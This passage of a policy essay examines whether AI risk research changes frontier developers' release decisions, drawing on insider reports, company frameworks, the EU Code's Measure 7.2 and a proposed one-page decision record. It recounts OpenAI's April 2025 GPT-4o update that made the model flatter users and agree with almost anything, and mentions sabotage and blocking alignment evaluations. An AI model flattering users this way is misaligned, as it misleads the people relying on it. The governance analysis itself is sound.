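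The sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The companies' replies were mostly about what they might do. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. That delay would be good evidence of risk research's influence if outsiders knew what had prompted it and how long it lasted.

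The report shows that findings about risk reach the staff and alarm some of them. It can't establish how many, because worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. It also concerns what executives might do in future, not a particular release that went ahead despite an objection.

One option under debate was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is correct, and it shows a weakness in using releases to measure the influence of risk research. A company that released nothing and used its strongest models for all its own research would look extremely cautious by that measure, but many of the dangers listed in its own policy, such as sabotage and runaway automation of research, would remain.

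A few insiders have raised similar concerns under their own names. Marks, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). Marks thought that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. If that is right, the research has persuaded the people who make the decisions, but their beliefs about what rivals will do keep them from acting on it.

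Documented cases of a company releasing a model despite an objection are rare, perhaps because such releases seldom happen or because companies seldom record them. In its reviews, METR disputed Anthropic's reasoning but agreed each time that the risk was low, so these are not examples. The clearest example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. By OpenAI's own account, some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its automated tests and a trial with users had gone well. It began withdrawing the update within days and later admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision.

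OpenAI had no test for flattery, so its testers could offer only an impression, while the product team had numbers. Flattery is a minor danger compared with a cyberattack, but the same thing could happen with a more serious risk, because a company that decides mainly by test scores will tend to overrule its experts on dangers it hasn't yet learned to measure.

Developers can also fail to act on warnings during training. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Those signals didn't change what staff did, and the public would probably never have heard of them without the break-in.

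### What would a useful record contain?

Developers already write documents for other purposes that could answer much of this question. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a review that takes place before staff begin using a new model. To show that the review had an influence, the record would need to include the dates of the review and of staff's first use of the model, the company's plan before the review, the findings that would have changed that plan, and any changes staff made as a result. Readers who learn only that the model passed can't tell whether it was safe enough to pass a demanding review or whether any model would have passed.

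OpenAI introduced a comparable check for models like Astra, which it calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation. A model has to pass it before staff may use the model. The easiest useful statistic to publish would be how many models have failed. If the evaluation had blocked three models out of 20, outsiders would know that it sometimes affects whether staff can use a model. If it had blocked none, they would want to know whether OpenAI had abandoned or retrained any models because it expected them to fail.

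OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In it, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

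A safety case is an argument for going ahead, usually written by people who want to. The finished version may be persuasive without showing whether anyone's mind changed along the way. Rejected drafts would be much more informative. If reviewers sent a case back because it relied on an untested filter, and the team delayed the run to test it, the two versions together would show that research affected a decision. OpenAI would need to keep the earlier draft, the reviewers' objections and the original start date. It should also record when its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group, as its 2025 framework allowed them to do.

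The EU Code comes closest to requiring companies to show whether risk research influenced a release. Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", requires each Model Report to justify why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must also explain how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators' input informed it. A company could answer that last point with a sentence such as "We carefully considered all external input." A better answer would list each of the evaluators' recommendations, with the company's response and the date.

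Measure 7.2 may not cover cancelled releases, because a model that never goes on the market, like GPT-6.1 Astra, may never have a Model Report. The AI Office therefore sees the reasons for releases but not for cancellations. The public hears about some cancellations but not about the warnings raised before releases. Someone would need both sets of information to work out how often a warning changes the outcome.

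A one-page record of each release decision would be enough to show whether risk research changed it. In a hypothetical case, a company records on 3 March that it plans to launch a model on 1 April. On 10 March, its testers report that the model has exceeded a published limit for hacking ability. The safety team recommends waiting six weeks for a new filter, and the head of sales estimates that the delay would cost $40 million. On 14 March, the chief executive decides to launch on time without the hacking tools, and two of the five members of the safety team object in writing. A reader could tell from this page that the research changed the product but not the launch date, and that the company rejected its own experts' advice. The reader would not have to infer what the company would have done without the test, because the 3 March plan records it.

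Companies would understandably object, because staff may write less frankly if they expect the public or a plaintiff's lawyer to read their words, and in California a record of internal doubts could help prove that a company's public statement about risk was misleading. One compromise would be to let outside reviewers with access to internal systems, such as the METR team at Anthropic, read every page and publish only how many warnings the company received, how many changed a plan, and how many releases went ahead over a written objection.

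A company could still cheat by writing down a reckless plan it never meant to carry out, so that its eventual decision looked cautious. Reviewers could guard against this by comparing the plan with the computing power the company had reserved, the advertising it had booked and the dates it had promised to customers.
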